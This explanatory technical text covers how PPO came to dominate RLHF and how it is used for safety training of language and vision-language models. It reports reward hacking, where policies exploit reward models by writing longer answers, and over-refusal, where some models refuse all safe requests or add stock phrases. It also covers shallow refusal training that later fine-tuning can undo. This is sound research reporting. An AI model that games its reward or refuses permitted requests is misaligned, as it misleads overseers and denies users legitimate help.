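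Fresh samples matter because a policy changes as it learns, and old answers no longer show its current mistakes. *Llama 2* notes that rejection sampling draws all its answers from the policy at the start of a round, whereas PPO draws each batch from the most recently updated policy. It adds that the difference shrank once Meta's researchers repeated rejection sampling over several rounds. A2C and REINFORCE also sample from the current policy, so fresh sampling doesn't explain the choice of PPO over them either.

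In-house experience is easier to document. John Schulman, PPO's lead author, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and Manke, introducing an interview with him for UC Berkeley, credits him with leading the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. Alec Radford co-wrote the PPO paper and the 2019 and 2020 language-model papers. Dario Amodei worked on the 2017 human-preferences paper and both language-model papers before he co-founded Anthropic. These people knew how to make PPO work and had the code. That probably mattered a lot because PPO's results depend so heavily on implementation details, although none of the papers gives it as a reason.

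PPO then spread beyond OpenAI through published code and settings. Ziegler and colleagues released a small version of their training program. For Llama 2, Meta used the same batch size (512 answers), minibatch size (64), number of gradient steps per minibatch (one) and clipping range (0.2) as InstructGPT. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to refuse questions it could not answer, running it through the DeepSpeed-Chat library and keeping the library's defaults for most settings.

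### Comparison or inheritance?

If PPO had won its place by comparison, the early papers would contain trials against other reinforcement learning algorithms on language models. They mostly compare PPO with imitation or with picking the best of several samples:

| System | Training algorithm | Other reinforcement learning algorithm reported | Result against picking the best of several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
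| GPT-2 fine-tuning, 2019 | PPO | None | Not reported |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | PPO | None | Similar quality at equal reward |
| WebGPT, 2021 | PPO | None | PPO did worse |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | PPO | None | Not reported |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | PPO | None | Not reported |
| Sparrow, 2022 | A2C | V-MPO, no significant gain | Best results from combining the two |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Rejection sampling, then PPO | None | Meta combined the two |

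WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web before answering questions, is the clearest case of PPO doing worse than an alternative in a direct comparison. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that people preferred the PPO-trained model to its imitation-trained starting point 58% of the time. They preferred the best of 64 answers from the starting model to a single one 68% of the time. Combining PPO with this sampling brought little further benefit, so the researchers left PPO out of the final models.

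WebGPT suggests several explanations for why best-of-64 sampling did better than PPO. Each of the 64 attempts could visit different websites, and the reward model could choose among them afterwards. The reward model had also learned mainly from answers by imitation-trained models and best-of-n sampling, which may have made it easier for PPO to exploit. In addition, PPO needed tuning and reduced the variety of the model's answers. However, best-of-64 uses more compute after training because it generates 64 answers to every question. A public chatbot would have to do this for every reply, which gives a company a reason to prefer PPO even where sampling produces better answers.

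DeepMind came closest to comparing reinforcement learning algorithms. It used A2C to train its dialogue system Sparrow, which was based on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that V-MPO, which restricts how far each update moves the policy, used more computation than A2C and brought no significant improvement. This result takes up only one sentence of the paper and concerns V-MPO rather than PPO. But Sparrow does show that a large developer could train a competitive assistant without PPO's clipped loss.

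The evidence suggests that language-model teams inherited PPO from earlier work. It outperformed rival algorithms on robots in 2017, became OpenAI's standard algorithm, and then spread to language-model training through shared authors, code and settings. *WebGPT* and the InstructGPT paper both cite the summarisation project when introducing their PPO stage. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that many other algorithms might do better. They named expert iteration, in which a model learns to imitate the best results of its own search, and simpler imitation on part of the comparison data. Keeping PPO was still a reasonable research decision, because the teams were testing whether human feedback worked at all, and changing the optimiser as well would have made the results harder to interpret. Direct comparisons with REINFORCE, DPO and GRPO came later.

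### How far was PPO the default?

Between 2017 and 2019, PPO was OpenAI's default for robots and games, while training on human preferences still used various algorithms. From 2019 to 2021, PPO was the standard choice in OpenAI's language-model work, although the final version of WebGPT did not use it.

PPO was most clearly the default in 2022 and 2023, though not every large developer relied on it. OpenAI and Anthropic used PPO, DeepMind used A2C, and Meta used mainly rejection sampling until its last round of training. According to the Sparrow paper, Google's LaMDA, a dialogue model from 2022, relied mostly on supervised fine-tuning. PPO was more firmly established as the default in academic writing. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes it as widely used for alignment, and Zheng and colleagues defined the third stage of training an assistant as PPO rather than reinforcement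 learning in general.

Teaching has kept PPO prominent since then, even as researchers moved to DPO and GRPO. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (November 2026) still explains RLHF through InstructGPT and PPO. RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* also covers PPO, but follows it with GRPO and newer variants, which it presents as a trend toward simplicity.

Public information about how commercial models were trained becomes sparse after ChatGPT. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI confirmed that it had used RLHF but withheld further details of the training method, citing competition and safety. Meta, by contrast, published Llama 2's learning rate, batch size, clipping range and KL coefficients four months later. When a developer discloses only that it used reinforcement learning, outsiders cannot tell whether the training run used a critic, a clipped loss or a KL penalty.

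## How is PPO used to make language models safer?

PPO makes rewarded behaviour more probable, so its effect on safety depends on the reward, the training prompts and any limits that developers add. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) compared several 52-billion-parameter models that Anthropic had trained by reinforcement learning, estimating how harmful their answers were to 64 prompts designed to provoke harmful output. A model rewarded only for helpfulness became more harmful as training went on, while models also rewarded for harmlessness became less harmful.

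### One reward for two goals

The simplest approach is to train one reward model on preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness, as in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the better of two answers. In a separate task, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic's researchers then ran PPO against the reward model's scores, with a KL coefficient of only 0.001. The KL divergence was usually below 100, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and the researchers thought it might be unnecessary.

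Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. The researchers trained reward models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data. A reward model trained on only one kind did significantly worse than chance on the other, which means it often preferred the wrong response, such as a full answer to a dangerous request. Larger models handled the conflict better. Giving harmlessness ten times the weight in the loss reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

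The conflict carried over into PPO. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated answers to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that training had emphasised harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well on harmful requests, whereas being helpful takes many skills. The labels made the problem worse because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful answer, so the data showed what to avoid but little about how to respond well to a harmful request. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during PPO partly solved the problem.

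In the final comparisons, the models trained on both goals were very helpful, and they were much harder to provoke into harmful responses than models trained only on helpfulness. The training also raised the average scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on standard language tests given without worked examples, but it lowered the scores of small models.

InstructGPT had no dedicated harmlessness training. Ouyang and colleagues compared the 175-billion-parameter versions of InstructGPT and GPT-3 on 1,729 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for measuring toxic language. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, because training had made it better at following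 instructions, including harmful ones.

The SFT model was the least toxic of the three, but labellers liked its outputs least, possibly because the outputs were very short or degenerate. InstructGPT improved on honesty. In tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

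### Feedback from written principles

Constitutional AI replaces human judgements of harm with a language model's judgements, guided by a short list of written principles. Human labels still supply the helpfulness half of the reward. Training has two stages:

1. **Revision.** A model trained only to be helpful answers red-teaming prompts. The researchers then prompt it to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite it, several times over. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
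2. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model picks the less harmful one according to one of 16 principles. These choices help train a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds with the same settings as in Anthropic's earlier project.

The second stage used 182,831 comparisons that AI labelled for harmlessness and 135,296 that people labelled for helpfulness. The AI labels are probabilities. If the judging model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.2, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1. With labels of 1 for A and 0 for B, training would keep pushing the scores further apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with probabilities than with labels of 1 and 0.

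They also tried letting the judging model reason step by step before choosing. This pushed its probabilities for each choice close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both goals. The new models also almost never gave evasive answers. However, the comparison favoured the new models because crowdworkers were told to prefer an explained objection to an evasive answer when both were equally harmless, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. The improvement therefore reflects a clearer description of good behaviour as well as the switch to AI labels.

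Too much training made some models overly harsh or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help and required no new human labels.

### Rewards built from rules

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves a lot to the judge. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used more detailed rules at OpenAI. They broke the desired behaviour down into simple statements, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is

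R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is one of these probabilities or a combination of several, and each w is a weight. The weights are chosen so that better answers outscore worse ones by at least 1. For each pair, the loss is

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

Suppose a user makes a dangerous request, and a refusal has a weight of 1.5, judgemental language −1.5 and compliance −2:

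| Answer | Helpfulness score | Contribution from rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Judgemental refusal | 0.8 | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 | 0.8 |
| Compliance | 2.0 | −2 | 0 |

The helpfulness model alone would rank compliance first. Adding the rules corrects the order, but the judgemental refusal scores only 0.8 higher than compliance, so that pair still has a loss of 0.2 and the weights would keep changing. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop. The researchers needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which they used to refine the instructions to the grading model.

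The researchers ran PPO with three kinds of reward. Members of the team then judged answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. An automatic grader also checked answers to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

| Reward during PPO | No disallowed content, human test | Safe requests not refused, human test | No disallowed content, WildChat |
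|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The helpfulness-only model probably looks so much better in the first column than in the last because only 70 prompts in the human test called for a firm refusal. The rules removed most of the harmful answers with almost no extra refusals of safe requests. Human labels removed nearly all the harmful answers, but the model then refused about one safe request in seven. Mu and colleagues prefer the rules because the rules score highest on a measure that weights the two errors equally. A developer who considered harmful answers much worse than needless refusals might choose the human labels.

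Needless refusals were partly due to gaps in the human data. In the first run with human labels, the model refused every safe request in the test set. The data had too few comparisons in which people ranked the refusal of a safe request low, and the researchers had to repair it before they could use it. Raising the share of prompts that should be refused also made the model safer but more likely to refuse safe requests.

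### A limit on harm

In the designs described so far, a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead set a limit on average harm and maximised helpfulness within it. Labellers ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety marks were used to train a cost model, whose score should be positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones.

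Labellers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

Write R̄ for the average reward and X for the average cost minus the limit. The problem is to maximise R̄ while keeping X at or below zero. The Lagrangian method turns this limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight μ, called the multiplier (the paper calls it λ, which is also the usual symbol for the GAE setting):

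min over policies, max over μ ≥ 0, of [ −R̄ + μX ]

Training alternates between the two parts. PPO updates the policy for the current μ, and then μ changes according to

log μ_new = log μ + αμX

where α is a learning rate. The multiplier rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. In the third round of training, the limit was −3, μ started at 1 and α was 0.04. With those settings, an invented series of average costs would change μ as follows:

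| Update | Average cost | X | μ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1.083 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.181 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 1.239 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 1.239 |
| 5 | −5 | −2 | 1.122 |

Each token has one advantage for reward and another for cost. Before clipping, their combined effect is

A = (A_reward − μA_cost) / (1 + μ)

For a token with a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.45, the combined advantage is 0.025 at μ = 1, so PPO makes the token slightly more probable. At μ = 1.239, the combined advantage is −0.026, so PPO makes the token less probable.

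The paper's formula clips the reward and cost terms separately, using the same minimum for both. That minimum is wrong for cost, because training has to reduce cost. If a harmful token's probability ratio has risen above 1 + ε, the token would get no gradient from the cost term to lower it. An implementation can avoid this by combining the reward and cost advantages before clipping once.

The method also needs more memory than ordinary RLHF because it adds a cost model and a second critic. If every network has 7 billion parameters, the six networks need 378 GB by the 16-byte count from the section on PPO runs, compared with 252 GB for the usual four.

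Dai and colleagues applied the method three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama. Each round included new preference data, and the second and third also added prompts from red-teaming. On their test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 points more helpful than Alpaca-7B on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players.

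The constraint, the new prompts and the extra labels all contributed to the fall in harmful answers. Two comparisons that used only first-round data give better evidence about the design. Ordinary PPO trained on single overall preferences improved helpfulness but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did. Subtracting the cost from the reward with a fixed weight also did worse than Safe RLHF at all seven weights tested, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal but worsened the other. GPT-4, which judged these comparisons, also preferred Safe RLHF to the moderate weights of 1 and 2.

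The constraint applies to the average cost, so it does not make every answer safe. If 90 answers have a cost of −5 and ten have a cost of +10, the average is −3.5, which satisfies a limit of −3 even though a tenth of the answers are harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that address this, such as HC-RLHF, which requires the safety limit to hold with high statistical confidence. Another, SafeDPO, optimises a similar constrained objective by supervised learning instead of PPO. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the constrained PPO design to models that read images.

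### Adaptive or fixed penalties

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that continually adjusting the multiplier makes training unstable. This could happen because the step in log μ is proportional to μ, so a persistent violation makes μ grow faster and faster. If the average cost in the example stayed at −1, μ would reach about 4 after ten updates and 16 after thirteen. In practice, a rising μ should bring the cost down before then, but the policy may respond too slowly and μ may overshoot.

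Their alternative keeps the weight fixed and applies the penalty only above the limit:

maximise R̄ − μ × max(X, 0)

Unlike the fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tested, this penalty disappears once the average cost is within the limit, so there is no incentive to sacrifice helpfulness to reduce harm further. Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough weight keeps the violation small. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 5, a weight of 50 keeps X at or below 0.1. The proof applies to the best possible policy, which PPO may not find, and the researchers used a moderate weight in their experiments without calculating the one the proof requires. As in Safe RLHF, the guarantee covers only the average cost.

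Human evaluators preferred the new method's answers in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The fixed penalty may not explain this preference, because the researchers also replaced the cost model. They found that the original cost model reacted to alarming words. For example, it marked as unsafe an answer that only told a novelist that a character without a lockpick should call a locksmith.

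Pandit and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training on comparisons. Five answers to one prompt give ten pairs but only five safety labels, so training the model to rank two safe answers can push one into the unsafe range. They therefore trained their cost model only to classify answers as safe or unsafe. Dai and colleagues, however, had found that a safety classifier reduced harm much less than their combined cost model. Comparing both penalties with the same cost model would help show whether the multiplier or the cost model matters more.

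### How deep does safety training go?

A model can pass ordinary safety tests by learning little more than how to begin a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, at 7 billion parameters, with their pretrained versions. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities at each position. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. (This measures the total effect of training after pretraining and is separate from the KL penalty.)

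In another experiment, the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal and let the pretrained models continue. Without these words, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and Gemma 85.4%. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the figures fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Neither model had received safety training, but both had learned during pretraining how a refusal usually continues.

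Safety training can therefore look successful even when it changes little beyond the first words of a model's answers. If the model doesn't refuse at the start of an answer, it is unlikely to stop later. Qi and colleagues argue that this also helps explain why later fine-tuning, even for harmless purposes, can weaken a model's safety.

### What makes it shallow?

The Llama 2 result doesn't isolate PPO's effect, because Meta also used other training methods, so the possible causes have to be considered separately.

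One possible cause is that PPO learns only from answers the policy generates. Qi and colleagues point out that once a policy reliably refuses at the start, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one. If one in 10,000 answers to harmful requests opened without a refusal, only about one in 20 batches of 512 answers would contain such an opening. GRPO has the same limitation because it also samples from the policy. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar gap because people rarely write example answers that begin harmfully and then refuse.

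The KL penalty does little to prevent shallow training, though it doesn't require it. Suppose a refusal earns 1, a harmful answer earns 0 and β is 0.1. The reference model opens with a refusal 10% of the time and always completes it. After any other opening, it still refuses 1% of the time. According to the formula for π*, the best policy would refuse 99.6% of the time after a non-refusal opening, and its reward minus the KL penalty would be 0.778. A policy that always opened with a refusal, but otherwise matched the reference model, would score 0.770. The deeper solution therefore scores only about 1% higher.

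Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, based on gradients, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They show that when a pretrained model already assigns high probability to the rest of a refusal, the later tokens have little effect on training. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This is 0.98 for an unlikely opening token with a probability of 0.02, but only 0.05 for a later token with a probability of 0.95.

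Lyu and colleagues derived their result for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Much of the reasoning should carry over to PPO, because its policy gradient also contains ∇log π. The critic may strengthen the effect. Once an answer has clearly become a refusal, a good critic already predicts its final reward, so the later tokens have advantages close to zero. However, the proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain, but their measured probabilities averaged around 0.5. The explanation is therefore plausible for part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

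*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow training to the token-by-token losses that supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO share. Several results suggest that those losses are not the whole cause, because changing only the data also affects how deep the training goes. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which extended the effect of safety training to later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100.

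Reinforcement learning can also produce deeper changes. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety, using rewards that a program can check. Divergence from the original model stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts, but low on general prompts. Divergence measures how much a model has changed rather than how safe it is, but this result shows that training on sampled answers can affect more than the opening words.

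The evidence therefore suggests that safety depends more on the situations and rewards that training covers than on PPO's clipped loss. The information needed for deeper safety may already be in the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply into the middle of answers and examined the network's internal activity at those points. A linear classifier could use this activity to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer further into the answer.

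## How is PPO applied to vision-language models?

A vision-language model such as LLaVA-1.5, the open model used in most of these experiments, has three parts. An image encoder (here CLIP ViT-L/14, a 24-layer network) turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers. A small projection layer converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna-7B, takes the converted image and the user's text as input and generates its answer one token at a time.

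In PPO, the image is part of the prompt, so the probability ratio, the clipped loss and the advantage formula stay the same. The policy, the reference model and the critic all need the image because their outputs depend on the state, which includes the image. The reward model, however, can score an answer from the text alone, and some developers use it this way.

### Which parts to train

Developers usually freeze the image encoder during PPO. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained the projection layer and the language model of LLaVA-1.5. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) also froze the projection layer and trained only low-rank adapters on the language model.

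Zhang and colleagues used 30,000 preference pairs to test whether training the projection layer during PPO helps. On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests given as plain text or with pictures, 0.89% of attacks succeeded with the layer frozen and 0.74% with it trained, a difference of one request out of 672. GPT-4V also compared the harmfulness of the new answers with the original model's, and this score fell from 19.3 with the layer frozen to 10.9 with it trained. The researchers suggest that training the layer helps the model detect harmful content in images. The GPT-4V comparison gives that idea some support, but the difference on MM-SafetyBench is too small to be evidence for it.

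### What the reward model has to know

Suppose a user shows the model a photograph of a parked motorcycle with no rider and asks whether the rider is a man or a woman. "The rider is a woman" is a fluent, direct answer, but it is false. A reward model that takes only text as input would give it the same score for any photograph, so PPO would reinforce confident descriptions whether or not they were true. Researchers call such unsupported claims hallucinations.

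A reward model benefits from seeing the image only if it interprets the image well. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* when they trained LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. They paid $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons. Crowdworkers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and considered helpfulness only if both had equally many. The reward model started from the SFT model, so it probably inherited many of its errors in reading images. In early experiments, the reward model sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations, and the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer answers.

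The researchers made three changes to the reward:

- **Facts about the image.** The reward model also received five human-written captions of the photograph, or a written explanation of the correct answer. It had these facts both in training and when scoring, but the policy never did.
- **Correct answers.** Some questions had a known answer, such as "yes" or option B. Getting it right earned 2 extra points.
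- **Length.** Each answer's score changed by c × (number of tokens) / 896, where c was −10 for general questions, −40 for detailed descriptions and +2.5 for complex reasoning.

A 300-token description would therefore lose 13.4 points, while an equally long answer to a reasoning question would gain 0.8. Answers that stopped before they were complete lost 8 points.

PPO ran for about 500 batches of 512 answers, with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and both γ and λ set to 1. The main policy had 7 billion parameters, and its reward model and critic had 13 billion each. Low-rank adapters allowed all four networks to fit on one GPU.

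| Training of the 7-billion-parameter policy | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7 billion | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13 billion | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| RLHF with the three changes | 13 billion | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality as a percentage of text-only GPT-4's score. MMHal-Bench rates hallucination on a scale from 0 to 6, using 96 questions that an earlier LLaVA model answered wrongly. MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general ability.

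The larger reward model made answers more appealing to the judge without reducing hallucination. The three changes did reduce it, but the experiment introduced them together, so the length penalty may have helped more than the captions. Hallucination also remained a large problem, since any rating below 3 means the answer contains a hallucination.

Sun and colleagues also tried using their improved reward model without reinforcement learning. They used its scores to discard 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's training data, then trained the model to imitate the rest. This raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 81.0 to at most 81.8 and left the other test results almost unchanged. One explanation they offer is that imitation gives a model no negative feedback about its own hallucinations, whereas PPO does when the reward model detects them.

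### Safety preferences, and PPO against DPO

LLaVA-RLHF dealt with accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues dealt with harmful requests by building a dataset of 100,788 preference pairs covering 53 kinds of harm. Each image came with an easy question, a harder question and a statement. Twelve models supplied the answers, and GPT-4V chose the better answer in each pair based on harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged each pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and the researchers discarded ties. An automatic classifier still marked 11.7% of the preferred answers as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones.

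The researchers then trained LLaVA-1.5 with PPO and with DPO on increasing amounts of this data. Before this training, 20.5% of the attacks in MM-SafetyBench succeeded, and 44.2% of the model's answers to HarmEval, the project's own safety test, were unsafe. The project also has a helpfulness test, HelpEval, where higher scores are better.

| Preference pairs | Attack success, PPO / DPO (%) | Unsafe on HarmEval, PPO / DPO (%) | HelpEval, PPO / DPO |
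|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.8 / 18.8 | 41.9 / 26.0 | 28.6 / 35.7 |
| 5,000 | 10.3 / 4.5 | 10.2 / 1.9 | 48.5 / 42.9 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 / 2.5 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 67.6 / 40.9 |
| 30,000 | 0.7 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 52.1 / 45.7 |
| 90,000 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 71.0 / 50.6 |

With less data, DPO made the model safer than PPO did, but from 30,000 pairs upward the two methods were about equally safe. PPO scored much higher than DPO on HelpEval at 90,000 pairs, but its score had fallen by 15 points between 10,000 and 30,000 pairs, so these results are noisy. On a second helpfulness test, both methods scored 70.0 with the full data.

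The paper's main results table compares the safest run of each method, which used 90,000 pairs for PPO and 30,000 for DPO. Three attacks succeeded against the PPO model (0.45%) and four against the DPO model (0.60%). Zhang and colleagues chose their settings to test the dataset, not to optimise either algorithm. PPO's learning rate was half of DPO's, which may partly explain its slower start. The experiment shows that PPO works for this purpose, but not that either method is better.

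### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

*Safe RLHF-V* adapts the constrained design of Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness and uses a Lagrange multiplier μ to penalise average harm above a limit. Its dataset, BeaverTails-V, contains independent judgements of helpfulness and safety. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the safety judgements, and both models take the image as input.

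Harmfulness took more preference data to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 preferences, the reward model predicted 82.2% of choices correctly, while the cost model predicted 54.5%, barely better than guessing. The cost model needed 15,000 preferences to reach 79.3%.

Ordinary multiplier updates could make the policy collapse. The remedy was to put a ceiling on μ:

new μ = μ + α × (average cost − limit), kept between 0 and a maximum

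In the paper's plotted training run, the adaptive multiplier μ quickly reached its ceiling and stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer. It then rose and fell with the cost before dropping to zero. Unlike in the text-only version, μ grows by addition and cannot pass the ceiling. Adapting μ also made its starting value less important. Win rates stayed near 70% for different starting values, whereas some fixed weights led to gibberish.

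GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the original models on five sets of questions. The average win rates, where 50% means no change, were:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.7% | 67.1% |

The paper's reported gains of 34.2% for safety and 34.3% for helpfulness appear to be relative to the 50% baseline, so each is about 17 percentage points.

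Training LLaVA-1.5 with PPO on safety preferences alone made it much safer. Its safety win rate on BeaverTails-V was 95.7%, compared with 57.9% for the constrained method. But it was less helpful, winning 58.5% of helpfulness comparisons on another dataset, VLGuard, compared with 79.3% for the constrained method. The constraint therefore balanced safety and helpfulness better but did not maximise safety.

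### A worked case: layer-wise PPO

LLaVA-1.5 normally takes its image features from the encoder's second-to-last layer. Other designs stop at an earlier layer to save computation, or combine several layers to get richer features. Bachu and colleagues found that safety training done with one layer's output does not reliably carry over to the output of other layers. To fix this, they ran PPO using the output of the affected layers. For a chosen layer, the encoder processes a harmless image up to that layer, and the frozen projection layer converts the result. The converted image and a harmful text request form the starting state. Training then follows ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, and the current and old policies both receive the same layer's features. The critic is a single layer on top of the backbone. They made 20 to 30 passes over the data at each iteration, far more than is common for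 language models.

They tested the result on three sets of harmful requests paired with harmless images, and used Llama Guard, an automatic classifier, to identify harmful answers. The first set combined ten requests with ten pictures. The second came from a published collection of red-teaming prompts, and the third paired requests from AdvBench, another public collection, with everyday photographs. The last row gives accuracy on VQA-v2, a standard test of answering questions about pictures.

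| Test, before → after PPO (%) | Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, first set | 75.4 → 45.2 | 70.0 → 47.5 | 48.5 → 21.3 | 64.6 → 38.0 |
| Harmful answers, second set | 53.8 → 18.4 | 49.3 → 9.6 | 48.6 → 3.5 | 50.6 → 10.5 |
| Harmful answers, third set | 83.3 → 67.9 | 53.5 → 37.8 | 51.2 → 21.6 | 62.7 → 42.4 |
| Correct answers about pictures | 24.8 → 24.9 | 47.3 → 46.5 | 74.1 → 73.3 | 48.7 → 48.2 |

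PPO reduced harmful answers in every group of layers without much loss of accuracy. The accuracy result is most informative for the last group, because a model using the first eight layers had little ability to answer questions about pictures even before PPO. Refusals of safe requests fell from 4.7% to 4.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data helped less, lowering harmful answers on the first set only to 55.1%.

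Three volunteers also rated a sample without knowing which version had written each answer. On the first set, they judged 50.2% of answers harmful before training and 16.7% after, which supports the overall finding. However, they judged only 29.5% of the original early-layer answers harmful, while Llama Guard had flagged 75.4%, so the automatic figures for the early layers may be too high.

The paper also argues that TRPO's guarantee of improvement extends to each layer. However, that guarantee applies to updates that satisfy TRPO's strict bound, which clipping does not enforce, and it concerns the reward model's score, not harm itself. The experiments are better evidence, but they lack a comparison in which a model is trained with PPO on the usual layer and tested on the others. That would show how much of the gain comes from training on each layer separately.

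The reward model was a version of GPT-2 trained on 160,000 text-only comparisons from Anthropic. It was good enough for this experiment because the requests were harmful whatever the picture showed. It could not detect answers that misdescribed the picture, or innocent-sounding requests that a picture made dangerous. It also had trouble with incoherent text, which Bachu and colleagues say explains the smaller gains at early layers.

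### When the picture decides what is safe

*Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a request that a text-only reward model can't handle. A user attaches a picture and asks how to transport "these items" across a border. The model should refuse if the picture shows drugs and help if it shows a suitcase. A reward model without the picture would give a refusal the same score in both cases.

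The policy can make this mistake too. Li and colleagues took ten dangerous requests that a model had handled correctly and replaced the pictures with harmless ones. The share of appropriate responses fell by 50% because the model kept refusing. Ten requests is a very small sample, but a test that counts only harmful answers would miss this failure.

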